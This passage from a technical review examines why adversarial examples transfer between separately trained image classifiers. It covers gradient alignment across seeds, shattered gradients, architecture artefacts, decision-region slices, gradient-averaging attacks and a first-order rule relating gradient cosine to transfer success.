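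One likely reason is that Shah and colleagues trained with an L2 penalty, which shrinks every weight slightly at each step. Melamed and colleagues prove that under such a penalty the frozen weights decay by a factor of $1-\eta\lambda$ per step, where $\eta$ is the learning rate and $\lambda$ the strength of the penalty. Shah and colleagues usually set $\lambda = 0.0005$ and started with a learning rate of 0.1, which fell by a quarter every 20 passes through the data. They also used momentum, which multiplies the effect of each step by about ten. On CIFAR-10, a weight that gets no signal from the data would fall to about 14% of its initial value in the first 20 passes, and to about 0.3% after 100. The theory therefore implies that little of these weights' initial values would remain in Shah and colleagues' networks if training lasted that long.

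The other reason is that Shah and colleagues tested the initial gradient, which is different from the initial weights. When training also changes the later layers, the outside part of the gradient is $\sum_i \delta_i \hat w_i$, where $\delta_i$ measures how strongly the output responds to neuron $i$. Suppose two neurons have frozen vectors $(1, 0)$ and $(0, 1)$. If both responses are 1 before training, the gradient is $(1, 1)$. If training changes them to 10 and −10, the gradient becomes $(10, -10)$, which is ten times longer and at a right angle to the initial one, even though the frozen vectors are the same. A network with another seed would have other frozen vectors, so the expected cosine between the outside parts of the two networks' gradients would still be zero.

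The two findings are therefore compatible. Melamed and colleagues ran the stronger test of cause and effect by changing the initial weights and observing the result, but their data left some directions completely unused. Shah and colleagues used ordinary datasets and common training settings. People often train image classifiers with an L2 penalty, so frozen weights probably explain only a small part of the disagreement between such classifiers.

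How much gradients grow during training also depends on how a network shrinks its internal maps. In *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension* (2018), gradients grew about tenfold in networks that average neighbouring values, but not in those that skip positions.

Shah and colleagues propose an explanation for where a trained network's gradients are large. They built images with a handwritten digit in one half and a meaningless square pattern in the other. When the digit was placed at the top or bottom at random, standard networks had large gradients in both halves. When the digit was always at the top, the gradients were large only there. The networks were apparently sensitive wherever a digit had appeared in any of the training images. But networks trained from different seeds should learn the same thing about where digits appear, so this explains which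 pixels have large gradients but not why the gradients' signs differ between networks.

### Runs that end in different solutions

The part of the gradient that training creates can also differ between seeds, because separate runs learn different functions. *Deep Ensembles* (Fort, Hu and Lakshminarayanan, 2019) trained convolutional networks of three sizes on CIFAR-10 from different initial weights. Snapshots from one run had similar weights and predicted similar labels. The final networks of different runs had almost orthogonal weights and disagreed on many more labels.

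The orthogonal weights alone would be weak evidence that the networks compute different functions, because reordering a layer's neurons, along with their connections, changes the order of the weights but not the function. Such reordering can't explain the networks' disagreement on labels. Fort and colleagues also tried four ways of varying a trained network's weights without retraining it. At similar accuracy, none produced predictions as varied as those of independent runs, and the gap was larger on harder datasets.

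A random seed sets the data order and the random image alterations as well as the initial weights. To test the effect of the first two, Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues (2019), in *Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, varied them while training copies of a network from the same initial weights. They then measured the error along the straight line between two copies' final weights. They counted the copies as having reached the same solution if the error stayed within two percentage points of the copies' average. For every network except the smallest, the error rose to the level of random guessing.

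Repeating the test with copies that split later in training showed that, from some point on, the order of the data no longer affected which solution a network reached.

| Network | Dataset | Share of training before data order stops mattering |
|---|---|---|
| LeNet | MNIST | 0% |
| VGG-16 | CIFAR-10 | 1.5% |
| ResNet-20 | CIFAR-10 | 3% |
| Inception-v3 | ImageNet | 16% |
| ResNet-50 | ImageNet | 20% |

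Runs can separate even when they see the data in the same order. In *The Butterfly Effect*, Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025) fixed every random choice, made two copies of a ResNet-20 and changed one copy's initial weights slightly. Changing a single weight was enough for the copies to reach different solutions. The same change had much less effect when made after 0.5% of training. Kwok and colleagues also found no reordering of neurons that reduced the error between the copies. They take this as a sign that the copies compute different functions, though a better search might still find such a reordering. Networks that started from pretrained weights were orders of magnitude more stable.

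None of this directly concerns input gradients. A theorem in *Selective Ensembles for Consistent Predictions* (Black, Leino and Fredrikson, 2021) comes closer. It shows that two classifiers with two possible labels can agree on every input and still have arbitrarily different gradients, except in a thin strip along the boundary between the labels. To construct such a pair, we take a classifier and an unrelated continuous, bounded function $g$. Where the classifier outputs the positive label, we add a constant to $g$ large enough to make it positive, and elsewhere we subtract a constant large enough to make it negative. Adding or subtracting a constant doesn't change a gradient, so the new function has the classifier's labels and the gradients of $g$, except near the boundary, where its gradients have to change because it must pass through zero. If two classifiers share a smooth boundary,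 their nonzero gradients on it are perpendicular to it and so point along the same line.

The theorem shows what is possible when two networks assign identical labels, but it doesn't show what training produces. Training loss constrains a network more than the labels do, because it also decreases as the probability of the correct label increases. But the loss depends only on the outputs at the training images, which are isolated points, while a gradient depends on how the output changes around a point. Two networks can therefore have the same loss on every training image and different gradients at all of them.

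Black and colleagues also found large differences in practice. On a dataset for predicting credit risk, models of similar accuracy shared, on average, fewer than two of their five most important features. *On Model Stability as a Function of Random Seed* (2019) found that gradient-based measures of importance also changed with the seed on sentences from film reviews and on a diabetes dataset, so the effect is not limited to images.

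Comparing two runs with the same initial weights but different data orders would help show whether independently trained networks' gradients disagree mainly because of frozen weights or because the runs reach different solutions. Both networks would have identical frozen weights outside the data's subspace. By the same calculation as before, those parts of the gradients would have a cosine of about 0.5 even if the two runs activated unrelated sets of neurons. Sharing the initial weights should therefore raise the cosine sharply if frozen weights are the main cause. If different solutions are the main cause, the cosine should stay low, because Frankle and colleagues found that data order alone leads runs to different solutions. Kwok and colleagues compared weights, losses and internal representations, but not input gradients, so their results don't show which cause is larger.

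### Depth and shattered gradients

The gradients of two solutions can differ more when each gradient changes quickly between inputs. Suppose two networks give the same output as each other at each of two neighbouring images. If both networks are nearly linear between the images, they must have nearly the same slope along the line joining those images. If their outputs rise and fall many times in between, their slopes at any one point can be completely different.

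Balduzzi, Frean and colleagues (2017), in *The Shattered Gradients Problem*, found that depth makes gradients change more quickly as the input changes. They first computed the gradients of untrained networks, with one input, one output and 200 ReLU neurons in each hidden layer, at 256 evenly spaced inputs between −2 and 2. With one hidden layer, the gradient drifted gradually, like a random walk. With 24 layers it looked like white noise, so the gradient at one input was almost no help in predicting the gradient at the next. They call such gradients "shattered". In the terms used for attacks, these networks have very low smoothness.

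The reason is that a network's gradient is a sum over paths from the input to the output. Each path contributes the product of its weights, provided that all its neurons are active. Before training, the contributions of different paths are uncorrelated, so the gradients at two inputs are correlated only through the paths that are active for both. For a typical pair of inputs, half the neurons in a layer are active for each input and a quarter are active for both. Of the neurons that are active for the first input, half are therefore also active for the second. After $D$ layers, the share of common paths, and with it the correlation, is

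$$\Big(\tfrac{1}{2}\Big)^{D}$$

With ten layers this is about 0.001. Residual networks such as ResNets add each layer's input to its output, and this route is open for every input. In a simplified residual network, each layer doubles the variance of the gradient but multiplies the covariance between two inputs by only 1.5, so the correlation is $(3/4)^D$, or about 0.06 with ten layers. Most ResNets also use batch normalization, which rescales the values inside the network. The correlation then falls only in proportion to $1/\sqrt{D}$, which is about 0.1 for 100 layers. Balduzzi and colleagues proved these results for fully connected networks and observed similar shattering in convolutional networks on real images.

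Shattering is a loss of correlation between one network's gradients at different inputs, and it doesn't imply that two networks have different gradients at the same input. Two identical copies of a network have a gradient cosine of 1, however shattered their gradients are. Two untrained networks with independent weights have an expected cosine of zero at any depth, so depth isn't needed to explain their disagreement. Applying the shattering results to separately trained networks requires assuming that some shattering survives training and that training doesn't give both networks the same fine pattern of active neurons. The first assumption is uncertain, because Balduzzi and colleagues expect shattering to decrease during training and leave its effect during training as an open problem. The second is more plausible, given how easily training runs diverge.

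The measured cosines give little support to the idea that depth is the main cause. Among the ResNets that Liu and colleagues compared, the gradients of the two deepest were at least as well aligned as those of the other pairs. This is a weak test, because the residual design of these networks limits shattering.

### Patterns from the architecture

Some of the structure in a gradient comes from the network's design and exists before training starts. The clearest examples come from downsampling, in which an image network reduces the resolution of its internal maps. A convolution with stride 2 downsamples by moving its filter two pixels at a time. *Smooth Deep Saliency* (2024) gives an example with a 16 by 16 image and a 2 by 2 filter whose weights are 1, 1, 1 and −1. The filter's positions don't overlap, so each pixel is multiplied by exactly one weight. The gradient of the summed output is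 therefore 1 for three pixels in every 2 by 2 block and −1 for the fourth, for any image.

Larger filters overlap unevenly. With a 3 by 3 filter and stride 2, some pixels meet four weights, others two and others only one. Backpropagating the gradient through such a layer produces the checkerboard artefacts described in *Fixed smooth convolutional layer for avoiding checkerboard artifacts in CNNs* (2020). The extreme case is a 1 by 1 filter with stride 2, which ResNet-34 and ResNet-50 contain. Only a quarter of the positions receive any gradient through that layer, always on the same grid (*Model Stitching and Visualization How GAN Generators can Invert Networks in Real-Time*, 2023).

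Max-pooling, another way to downsample, keeps the largest value in each small window. Backpropagation sends the whole gradient to the position of that value, whereas average-pooling spreads it evenly across the window. In *Saliency Strikes Back*, Muzellec, Fel and colleagues (2023) measured how much of a ResNet-50's gradient consists of high frequencies, meaning rapid changes between neighbouring pixels. This share jumped at each max-pooling step. An untrained ResNet-50 showed a similar trend, so training isn't the source. Replacing max-pooling with average-pooling clearly reduced the effect, and VGG-16 behaved similarly.

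Two networks whose gradients repeat on the same grid can still have very different gradients, because the weights determine the values on the grid. If a second network in the 2 by 2 example has the weights 1, −1, 1 and 1, its gradient repeats on the same grid as the first network's, but the cosine between them is zero. Sharing a grid mainly makes the cosines that arise by chance vary more widely. If the networks have different designs, the large entries of their gradients may also fall on different pixels or at different frequencies. If half of each gradient's squared length comes from a fine pattern that doesn't match the other network's, the cosine between the full gradients is half the cosine between the remaining parts.

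Muzellec and colleagues treat the gradient's high frequencies as noise because removing them hardly worsened its predictions of how the output responds to small input changes. That is reasonable for explaining a network's decisions, but it doesn't carry over to attacks. An attacker who follows the gradient also changes the image in its high-frequency directions, and to a first approximation every component of the gradient helps raise the surrogate's loss. If the target's gradient has an unrelated high-frequency pattern, the part of the perturbation budget spent on those directions achieves little on the target.

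Vision transformers downsample differently, by cutting the image into square patches, often 16 by 16 pixels, and multiplying each patch by the same matrix. This is equivalent to a convolution whose filter width and stride both equal the width of the patch. The gradient on every patch is therefore a weighted sum of the same patterns, the rows of the matrix, and no filter spans the edge between two patches. The patches then exchange information through attention, a weighted averaging in which the weights depend on the image. A standard vision transformer has no later pooling or strides to add a finer grid.

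Consistent with this, Muzellec and colleagues found that filtering out high frequencies improved gradient-based explanations less for a vision transformer than for convolutional networks. They suspect that a different mechanism is at work in transformers, but they did not isolate the effect of attention. If the two families concentrate their gradients at different frequencies, the gradients of a transformer and a convolutional network should have a lower cosine similarity than those of two convolutional networks. Muzellec and colleagues compared frequencies but did not measure cosine similarity between networks.

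## What pictures of the loss surface and decision regions show

An input gradient describes how a network behaves very close to an image. Attacks move the image further than that, and an attack transfers if the target network mislabels the altered image, whatever the target's gradient was at the original. To see how networks behave over these distances, researchers plot a plane through input space and colour each point by the network's output there.

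### Drawing a slice

Take an image $x$ and two perpendicular directions, $a$ and $b$, each of length 1. Each point $(u, v)$ of the picture stands for the image

$$x(u,v) = x + u\,a + v\,b$$

with the original at the centre. We run a network on a grid of these images and colour each point by the predicted label. Points with the same label form a decision region, and the edge between two regions is a decision boundary. Since every network can receive exactly the same images, we can lay the pictures of several networks over one another.

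The distance between two points in the slice equals the Euclidean distance between the two images. Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues (2026) point out in *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries* that projections, which compress all the dimensions into two, distort distances and can put different images in the same spot. A slice avoids both problems but leaves out every image outside the plane.

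The colours can also show the loss, but Yu, Liu and colleagues (2018) found in *Interpreting Adversarial Robustness* that this produces large blank areas. With two labels, a probability of 0.99 for the true label gives a loss of 0.01, and 0.9999 gives 0.0001. Both look like zero on a colour scale that runs up to 10, although the gap between the logits is 4.6 in the first case and 9.2 in the second. They therefore plot the gap, the true label's logit minus the highest other logit, which is positive where the network is right and zero on the decision boundary.

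### Five networks on one plane

Liu and colleagues drew slices for the same five ImageNet networks whose gradients they had found to be nearly orthogonal. They used a single photograph of an anemone fish. The horizontal axis was VGG-16's input gradient, and the vertical axis was a random direction perpendicular to it.

Each network assigned the correct label to a patch around the centre, and the outlines of the five patches nearly coincided. The patches were narrower along VGG-16's gradient than along the random direction. This is consistent with a larger test on 100 images, in which random noise with a root-mean-square size of about 24 brightness levels (out of 255) fooled the five networks on 14% to 33% of the images, while one-step attacks of the same size transferred at least 75% of the time.

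The patches were also narrow on the left, where the image moves against VGG-16's gradient and the probability of the correct label should rise. Liu and colleagues attribute this to the gradient changing direction as the image moves.

Just beyond the boundary on the gradient side, all three ResNets output "orange". Further out, the labels differed between networks, even among the ResNets. On other images too, when iterated attacks on VGG-16 fooled both networks of a pair, the two gave the same wrong label in 13% to 40% of cases. Little of this agreement is explained by some labels being common mistakes for every network. The most frequent, "jigsaw puzzle", made up at most 15% of any network's answers, so two networks answering independently would both give it at most about 2% of the time.

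Across the plane, each network output only 9 to 21 of the 1,000 possible labels. Liu and colleagues use this to explain why one-step targeted attacks almost always fail. Such an attack can only reach images on a single line, and the attacker's chosen label is probably nowhere on that line. In their tests, these attacks produced the chosen label on no more than 1% of images, even on the network used to compute them. The plane only illustrates this explanation, though, because it contains the gradient for an untargeted attack, and a targeted attack follows a different gradient.

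For targeted attacks they drew another plane. Its horizontal axis ran from the same photograph to an adversarial image computed on four of the networks together, leaving out ResNet-101. The regions that those four networks gave the attacker's label overlapped closely. ResNet-101 gave that label to a much smaller region with nearly the same centre. An image near the common centre would therefore fool all five networks, while one near the edge of the four networks' overlap would fool only those four.

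In the first plane, VGG-16's patch contained a small hole where the network misclassified the image. No other network had a hole there, so an adversarial example from inside it would not transfer. Liu and colleagues suggest that such holes partly explain why very small changes transfer poorly. Changes with an average size of 1.2 to 1.6 brightness levels always fooled the network they were made on, but fooled the others on at most 16% of images. At about 23 levels, iterated attacks fooled the others on 61% to 95% of images.

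The hole is a single observation, and the other networks' patches are not always solid either. In another test, Liu and colleagues moved an image along VGG-16's gradient and recorded whether ResNet-152 classified it correctly. The prediction soon became wrong, then became correct again more than once before staying wrong. A larger step along a surrogate's gradient is therefore not always more effective.

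### Averaging out local fluctuations

Nearly identical decision regions are hard to reconcile with nearly perpendicular gradients, unless the gradients differ mainly in fine detail. Wu, Zhu and colleagues (2018) propose this explanation in *Understanding and Enhancing the Transferability of Adversarial Examples*. They argue that accurate networks have similar loss surfaces on a large scale, but that each surface also has its own small ripples, which distort the gradient at any single point.

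Their argument builds on the shattered gradients that Balduzzi and colleagues described and on a study of saliency maps, *SmoothGrad* (Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues, 2017). Smilkov and colleagues tracked the gradient of a label's score along a short line between two images that look identical to a person. The network classified every image on the line correctly, but the gradient's entries for one pixel changed sharply, even relative to the gradient's largest entry. Smilkov and colleagues got clearer maps by averaging the gradients of many noisy copies of an image, though they judged the clarity by eye.

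Wu and colleagues use the same average to attack:

$$G(x) = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} \nabla_x L(\theta,\, x+\xi_i,\, y), \qquad \xi_i \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2 I)$$

Each $\xi_i$ is fresh Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ in every pixel value, and $m$ is the number of copies. With many copies, $G$ approaches the gradient of a smoothed loss surface, whose height at each point is the average loss over noisy versions of that point. The averaging removes ripples that are narrow compared with the noise but keeps slopes that continue over longer distances.

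In the main ImageNet experiments, $\sigma$ was 15 brightness levels, and the attack could also change each value by up to 15. A noisy copy is therefore about as far from the original, in Euclidean distance, as the furthest image the attack may reach. So the averaged gradient describes the slope over roughly the attack's whole range, while the plain gradient describes it only at the starting point.

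To test the idea, Wu and colleagues measured the cosine between the surrogate's averaged gradient and the target's ordinary gradient on 5,000 images. They tested two pairs of networks, one made up of two VGG networks and the other of a DenseNet-121 and a VGG-13. (A DenseNet is a convolutional network in which each layer receives the outputs of many earlier layers.) For both pairs, the cosine was higher than with the surrogate's ordinary gradient, and it rose steadily with the number of copies.

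A simple model shows how large the gain could be. Suppose that a share $q$ of the squared length of the surrogate's gradient belongs to the smooth part, and that the rest is independent for each copy and unrelated to the target. Averaging $m$ copies then multiplies the cosine by

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{q + (1-q)/m}}$$

If $q$ is 0.05 and the plain cosine is 0.02, averaging 20 copies raises the cosine to 0.064, and no number of copies can raise it above 0.089, which is an angle of 85 degrees. The target's ripples keep the cosine low, because averaging removes only the surrogate's. If the smooth part has the same 5% share in the target's gradient, the cosine could reach only $\sqrt{0.05}$, or 0.22, even if the two networks' smooth parts were identical.

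Wu and colleagues also chose a plane to separate the two parts of the gradient. They took a photograph of a table lamp, with ResNet-34 as the surrogate and DenseNet-121 as the target. The horizontal axis was ResNet-34's gradient averaged over 1,000 noisy copies. The vertical axis was the remainder of its plain gradient $g$,

$$h = g - (g \cdot \hat G)\,\hat G$$

where $\hat G$ is the averaged gradient scaled to length 1. A small step in either direction fooled ResNet-34. On DenseNet-121, a small step along the averaged gradient also changed the label, but even a large step along the remainder did not. This is what we would expect if the remainder consists mostly of ResNet-34's own ripples.

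It also covers only one photograph and one pair of networks, so the transfer rates are better evidence. Wu and colleagues measured these rates using iterated attacks on 5,000 ImageNet images that all the networks classified correctly.

| Surrogate | Target | Plain gradient | Averaged gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet-121 | ResNet-152 | 50.1% | 80.6% |
| ResNet-152 | DenseNet-121 | 52.5% | 81.3% |
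| ResNet-152 | VGG-13 | 47.7% | 71.1% |
| VGG-13 | ResNet-152 | 14.3% | 33.5% |
| VGG-19 | VGG-13 | 92.0% | 96.1% |

Both attacks computed 100 gradients per image, so the gain doesn't come from extra computation. But the plain attack took 100 steps, while the averaged attack took five steps with 20 copies each, and a plain attack with many steps may fit its surrogate too closely. One-step attacks rule out that explanation, because averaging still raised their transfer rate from 34.4% to 66.7% with DenseNet-121 as the surrogate and ResNet-152 as the target. The averaged attack used 20 times as many gradients in this one-step comparison, but the first comparison showed a gain with equal computation.

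Averaging hardly helped when the surrogate was a poor classifier. LeNet, a small early network, reached only 76.9% accuracy on CIFAR-10, and averaging raised its transfer rate to a ResNet-20 only from 30.8% to 31.7%. Wu and colleagues suggest that LeNet's decision boundary is very different from those of accurate networks, which would leave little shared structure for smoothing to uncover. The amount of noise also matters, because too little leaves the ripples in place and too much mixes in gradients from images so far away that the average no longer fits the original.

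Similar decision regions can't fully explain transfer. Similarity is the same in both directions, but the table shows that attacks between ResNet-152 and VGG-13 transfer better in one direction than in the other.

### Whether the regions recur

Both of these planes show the area around a single photograph. In *Can Neural Nets Learn the Same Model Twice?*, Somepalli, Fowl and colleagues (2022) compared pairs of networks on 500 planes, each passing through three CIFAR-10 training images. They gave both networks the same 2,500 points on each plane and calculated the share of points that both labeled the same way.

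| Architecture | Agreement between seeds | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 83.7% | 95.3% |
| VGG-19 | 80.9% | 93.1% |
| Vision transformer | 75.1% | 75.5% |
| MLP-Mixer | 66.5% | 82.0% |

MLP-Mixer cuts the image into patches, like a vision transformer, but processes them with fully connected layers instead of attention. The networks in the table were all trained with ordinary gradient descent. Sharpness-aware minimization raised the ResNet-18 agreement to 87.2%. It also raised the gradient cosine in Zhang and colleagues' experiments, so in this case the decision regions and the gradients both became more similar.

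It's hard to judge how high 84% is, because each plane passes through three images that an accurate network has learned to label correctly. Two such networks would give the same labels near those images even if they were otherwise unalike. The comparisons between architectures are more informative. The convolutional networks all had similar regions, but the vision transformer, MLP-Mixer and a plain fully connected network differed from them and from one another. For example, on a plane through an airplane, a frog and a bird, the vision transformer and MLP-Mixer consistently had a region labelled "automobile" that the convolutional networks lacked.

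The decision regions of wider convolutional networks tended to agree more between seeds, but agreement didn't always rise with width. Somepalli and colleagues trained ResNet-18s of many widths after replacing 20% of the training labels with wrong ones. Very narrow and very wide networks agreed well between runs. Agreement fell sharply at a width of about 10, where a network has only just enough capacity to fit the training data. A standard ResNet-18 has a width of 64. At a width of about 10, the regions split into many small fragments that differed from run to run.

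Distillation, in which one network learns from another's outputs, also increased agreement. Almost every student network agreed with its teacher more than a network with the same architecture and initial weights that was trained on the ordinary labels. This may partly explain why Papernot and colleagues' surrogates, which learned from labels assigned by the network under attack, worked so well.

These planes cover much longer distances than an attack does. If two CIFAR-10 images differ by a quarter of the brightness range in a typical pixel value, they are $0.25\sqrt{3072}$, or about 13.9, apart. A common budget for attacks on CIFAR-10 is 8 brightness levels per value, which allows a change of length 1.7 at most. The distance between any two of the three images is then about eight times the longest change an attacker can make, and most of the 2,500 points are out of reach. So the scores show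 that separately trained networks divide up the space between images in similar ways, but their gradients at the images themselves could still be very different.

### What a slice leaves out

For an ImageNet network, a slice shows two of 150,528 dimensions, and what we see can depend on which two we choose. We can easily check this with the four-input classifiers from the worked case. The surrogate has weights $(1, -2, 3, -1)$, the target has weights $(2, 1, 1, 2)$, and their gradients are 85 degrees apart.

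The choice of axes can hide a difference between two classifiers' gradients. Suppose the horizontal axis is the surrogate's gradient and the vertical axis is the direction $(-1, 1, 1, 0)$, scaled to length 1. Moving vertically changes neither score, so both boundaries are vertical lines, the surrogate's at a distance of 0.10 from the input and the target's at 1.55. The target may then appear to respond to the same direction as the surrogate, only less strongly. If we replace the vertical axis with the part of the target's gradient that is perpendicular to the surrogate's, the boundaries cross at 85 degrees, and the target's is only 0.13 from the input along the new axis.

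Liu and colleagues' slices are of the first kind, because in so many dimensions a random direction is almost perpendicular to every network's gradient, and VGG-16's gradient has an average cosine of 0.02 with those of the ResNets. For an image with that cosine, about 99.96% of the squared length of a ResNet's gradient lies outside the plane. The matching outlines therefore show only that, for this photograph, the five networks tolerate changes of similar size in these two directions, not whether their gradients agree.

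Yu and colleagues used one image to show that the distance to the decision boundary in a slice depends on the axes chosen. In a slice along random directions, the boundary was far from the image. When they replaced one axis with an attack direction, the boundary was very close, in some cases within a single brightness level. This held for three attacks with different loss functions.

What a plane shows also depends on the images used to define it. Somepalli and colleagues drew planes through images whose pixels they had shuffled, and found large, almost uniform regions with none of the structure that appears between real images. They also proved that a network whose output changes slowly enough with the input gives nearly the same output for almost all images made of random pixels. Two networks could therefore look very similar or completely different on such a plane, depending only on whether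 they assign the same label to noise.

A slice can also make a large region look small. If a long tube of misclassified images passes through the plane, the slice shows only a small disc, so the hole in VGG-16's patch need not be an isolated pocket. Paiton and colleagues looked for such pockets in more dimensions. For each of 100 CIFAR-10 test images, they searched for the shortest change that altered the label, then for the shortest one perpendicular to it, and so on for up to about 50 directions. They then tested random mixtures of these directions. The boundary stayed close to the image, and its distance grew slowly and smoothly as they added directions, which contradicts the idea that adversarial examples are isolated points.

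This doesn't settle the question of the hole. Paiton and colleagues located the boundary in each mixed direction with a binary search, which finds one crossing and can miss others, such as the places where ResNet-152 returned to the correct label. They also studied each network separately. If only one network misclassifies the images in a region, attacks that end there won't transfer, however large the region is.

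Pictures of the loss over the weights use the same construction. *Visualizing the Loss Landscape of Neural Nets* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2017) plots the average loss over a dataset at $\theta + \alpha\delta + \beta\eta$, where $\delta$ and $\eta$ are random directions in weight space. These pictures have an additional problem with scale. In a ReLU network, we can multiply one layer's weights by 10 and divide the next layer's by 10 without changing any output. A step of fixed size is then smaller relative to the first layer's weights and larger relative to the next layer's, so the same function gives a different picture.

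Li and colleagues correct for differences in weight scale by scaling each filter in the random directions to the length of the matching filter in the network. But *Investigating generalization capabilities of neural networks by means of loss landscapes* (2024) reports that the values inside some networks still grow uncontrollably along the scaled directions, and *Roughness Index for Loss Landscapes of Neural Network Models* (2021) notes that the picture still depends on which random directions are drawn. Slices of input space also depend on the directions chosen, but they avoid the scale problem because pixel values have a fixed range and rescaling the layers doesn't change how the output depends on the image.

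Plotting the loss over the weights and plotting it over the input can also lead to opposite conclusions about the same networks. Yu and colleagues compared two ResNets for CIFAR-10, one with standard and one with adversarial training. Under attack, the standard network's accuracy fell to 0%, while the other's was 44.71%. When the loss was plotted over the weights, both networks had the same wide, flat valley. When it was plotted over the input, the image lay in a narrow, steep-sided pit for the standard network and on a broad, flat floor for the adversarially trained one.

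## How the angle between gradients limits an attack

In the four-input example, the surrogate's L2 step achieved 8% of the largest possible reduction in the target's score, and the cosine between the two gradients was also 0.08. Demontis and colleagues derive the same relation for any surrogate and target, if the target's loss is close to linear over the distance the attack covers.

### The first-order rule

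Let $g$ be the surrogate's input gradient and $h$ the target's, both at the original image. To a first approximation, a change $\delta$ raises the target's loss by $\delta \cdot h$. With an L2 budget $\epsilon$, the best step on the surrogate is $\epsilon\, g/\|g\|_2$, and substituting it gives

$$\Delta L_{\text{target}} \approx \epsilon\,\frac{g \cdot h}{\|g\|_2} = \epsilon \,\|h\|_2\, \cos(g,h)$$

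A white-box attack steps along $h$, so its cosine is 1 and it raises the loss by $\epsilon\|h\|_2$. The gradient cosine is therefore the fraction of the white-box loss increase that the transfer attack achieves. A cosine of 0.02 gives 2% of that increase, a cosine of 0 gives none, and a negative cosine means the attack makes the target more confident in the true label.

A low cosine doesn't doom an attack. If the target's gradient is long enough, 2% of the white-box effect can still change the label.

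With a maximum-norm budget, the surrogate's step is $\epsilon \operatorname{sign}(g)$, and its share of the white-box effect is

$$\frac{\sum_i \operatorname{sign}(g_i)\, h_i}{\sum_i |h_i|}$$

If the signs of the two gradients match on pixels that account for 51% of the target's total gradient and differ on the rest, the attack has 2% of the white-box effect.

### Testing the rule on small classifiers

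Demontis and colleagues measured three quantities. The first two come from the rule: the size of the target's gradient and the gradient cosine. The third is the variability of the surrogate's loss, which is the variance of the loss at a given attack point when the surrogate learns from different samples of the same kind of data:

$$V = \mathbb{E}_D\big[L^2\big] - \mathbb{E}_D\big[L\big]^2$$

where $D$ is the training sample. If $V$ is high, an attack may climb to a peak that exists only for the surrogate's particular sample, and the target probably won't share it.

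Only the cosine can be compared between different types of classifier. For example, a weakly regularized logistic regression had the largest gradients in the digit experiment but was not the easiest classifier to fool.

That experiment used MNIST images of 8s and 9s. The classifiers included logistic regression, support vector machines, random forests and neural networks with two hidden layers of 50 neurons. Demontis and colleagues trained a simpler and a more complex version of each, usually by changing how strongly training penalized large weights. They trained the surrogate and the target on separate sets of 5,900 images, as if an outsider had collected the surrogate's data.

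The simpler targets had smaller gradients and were harder to fool in white-box attacks. Attacks from simpler surrogates transferred better on average, even when the surrogates were trained on only a fifth of the surrogate data. The simpler surrogates' losses also varied less between training samples. Surrogate-target pairs with a higher gradient cosine had a higher ratio of transfer error to white-box error, as the rule predicts.

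The second experiment tested detectors of Android malware. Each app was represented by 5,000 yes-or-no features, such as the permissions it requests, and the attacker could add up to 30 features but remove none. Simpler surrogates again did better. Demontis and colleagues compared simpler and more complex surrogates in ten repetitions. Their p-values imply that, for each of five learning algorithms, the simpler surrogate did better in all ten repetitions on digits and at least nine on malware. The repetitions used the same datasets, so they are not fully independent, but the pattern is very consistent.

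Random forests have no input gradient, so the rule doesn't cover them, yet attacks on digits transferred to them easily. One tree classified an image by whether a certain pixel exceeded 0.002 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the attack raised that pixel from 0 to 0.028. The forests were much more robust on malware, where the attack changed only a few features and was likely to leave many of the trees unaffected.

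A third experiment used photographs of faces to study poisoning, in which the attacker adds harmful examples to the target's training data. Simpler and more complex surrogates did not differ significantly, perhaps because each classifier trained on only 300 images. In poisoning attacks on digits, the best surrogates generally matched the target's complexity. The advantage of simpler surrogates is therefore a finding about adversarial examples, which the face experiment didn't test.

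It also comes from two-label tasks and small classifiers, and a more recent result suggests some caution about larger networks. *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025) ranked 68 defended CIFAR-10 networks by their resistance to white-box attacks and used one from each tenth of the ranking as a surrogate. If smaller gradients generally made better surrogates, we might expect attacks to transfer better from the more resistant networks. The correlations between resistance and transfer ranged from −0.5 to 0.5, depending on the attack, and the paper concludes that resistance isn't a significant factor. But with only ten surrogates, even a true correlation of 0.5 could easily go undetected.

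### A worked budget

Liu and colleagues' measurements allow a rough test of the rule on ImageNet networks. For images of the same dimensions, the root-mean-square size of a change is proportional to its L2 length.

The smallest attacks, at 1.21 to 1.55 brightness levels, always fooled the network they were made on but rarely fooled any other. If the target's loss were linear, a step along the surrogate's gradient would have to be $1/\cos(g,h)$ times as long as a step along the target's own gradient to have the same effect. That is 25 times as long at a cosine of 0.04, 50 times at 0.02 and 100 times at 0.01.

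The table compares these requirements with the one-step attacks that Liu and colleagues tested. The fourth column gives the average size of the small attacks made on the target itself, and the fifth gives that size divided by the cosine.

| Surrogate | Target | Cosine | Small attack on the target | Size needed if linear | Size tested | Images fooled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-152 | ResNet-101 | 0.04 | 1.24 | 31 | 23.5 | 87% |
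| ResNet-50 | ResNet-152 | 0.03 | 1.25 | 42 | 23.5 | 75% |
| ResNet-152 | VGG-16 | 0.02 | 1.55 | 78 | 23.5 | 80% |
| VGG-16 | GoogLeNet | 0.02 | 1.27 | 64 | 23.7 | 93% |
| GoogLeNet | ResNet-50 | 0.01 | 1.21 | 121 | 23.5 | 83% |

In every row, the attack worked on most images with a smaller change than the linear calculation requires. In the last row, the calculated change is nearly half the brightness range, about five times what Liu and colleagues used.

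The size of the perturbation explains some of this surplus, since Gaussian noise of about the same size also fooled the networks on some images, even though on average it has no first-order effect on the loss. But the one-step attacks fooled every network more than twice as often as the noise did, so the direction of the surrogate's gradient matters a lot, apparently more than the cosine at the original image suggests. Perhaps this direction keeps raising the target's loss farther from the image, where the target's gradient has changed.

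The comparison is rough, mainly because the small attacks give only an upper limit on the distance to a misclassified image. Liu and colleagues didn't penalize distance when they searched for these attacks, and the size of the attacks depended on the search's learning rate, so the shortest harmful changes could be considerably smaller. If the true distance for ResNet-101 were 0.94 levels instead of 1.24, the linear calculation would fit the first row. To fit the last row, the distance would have to be 0.23 instead of 1.21. The surplus is therefore uncertain for the better-aligned pairs and more convincing for the worse-aligned ones, although a cosine rounded to 0.01 could be anything from 0.005 to 0.015.

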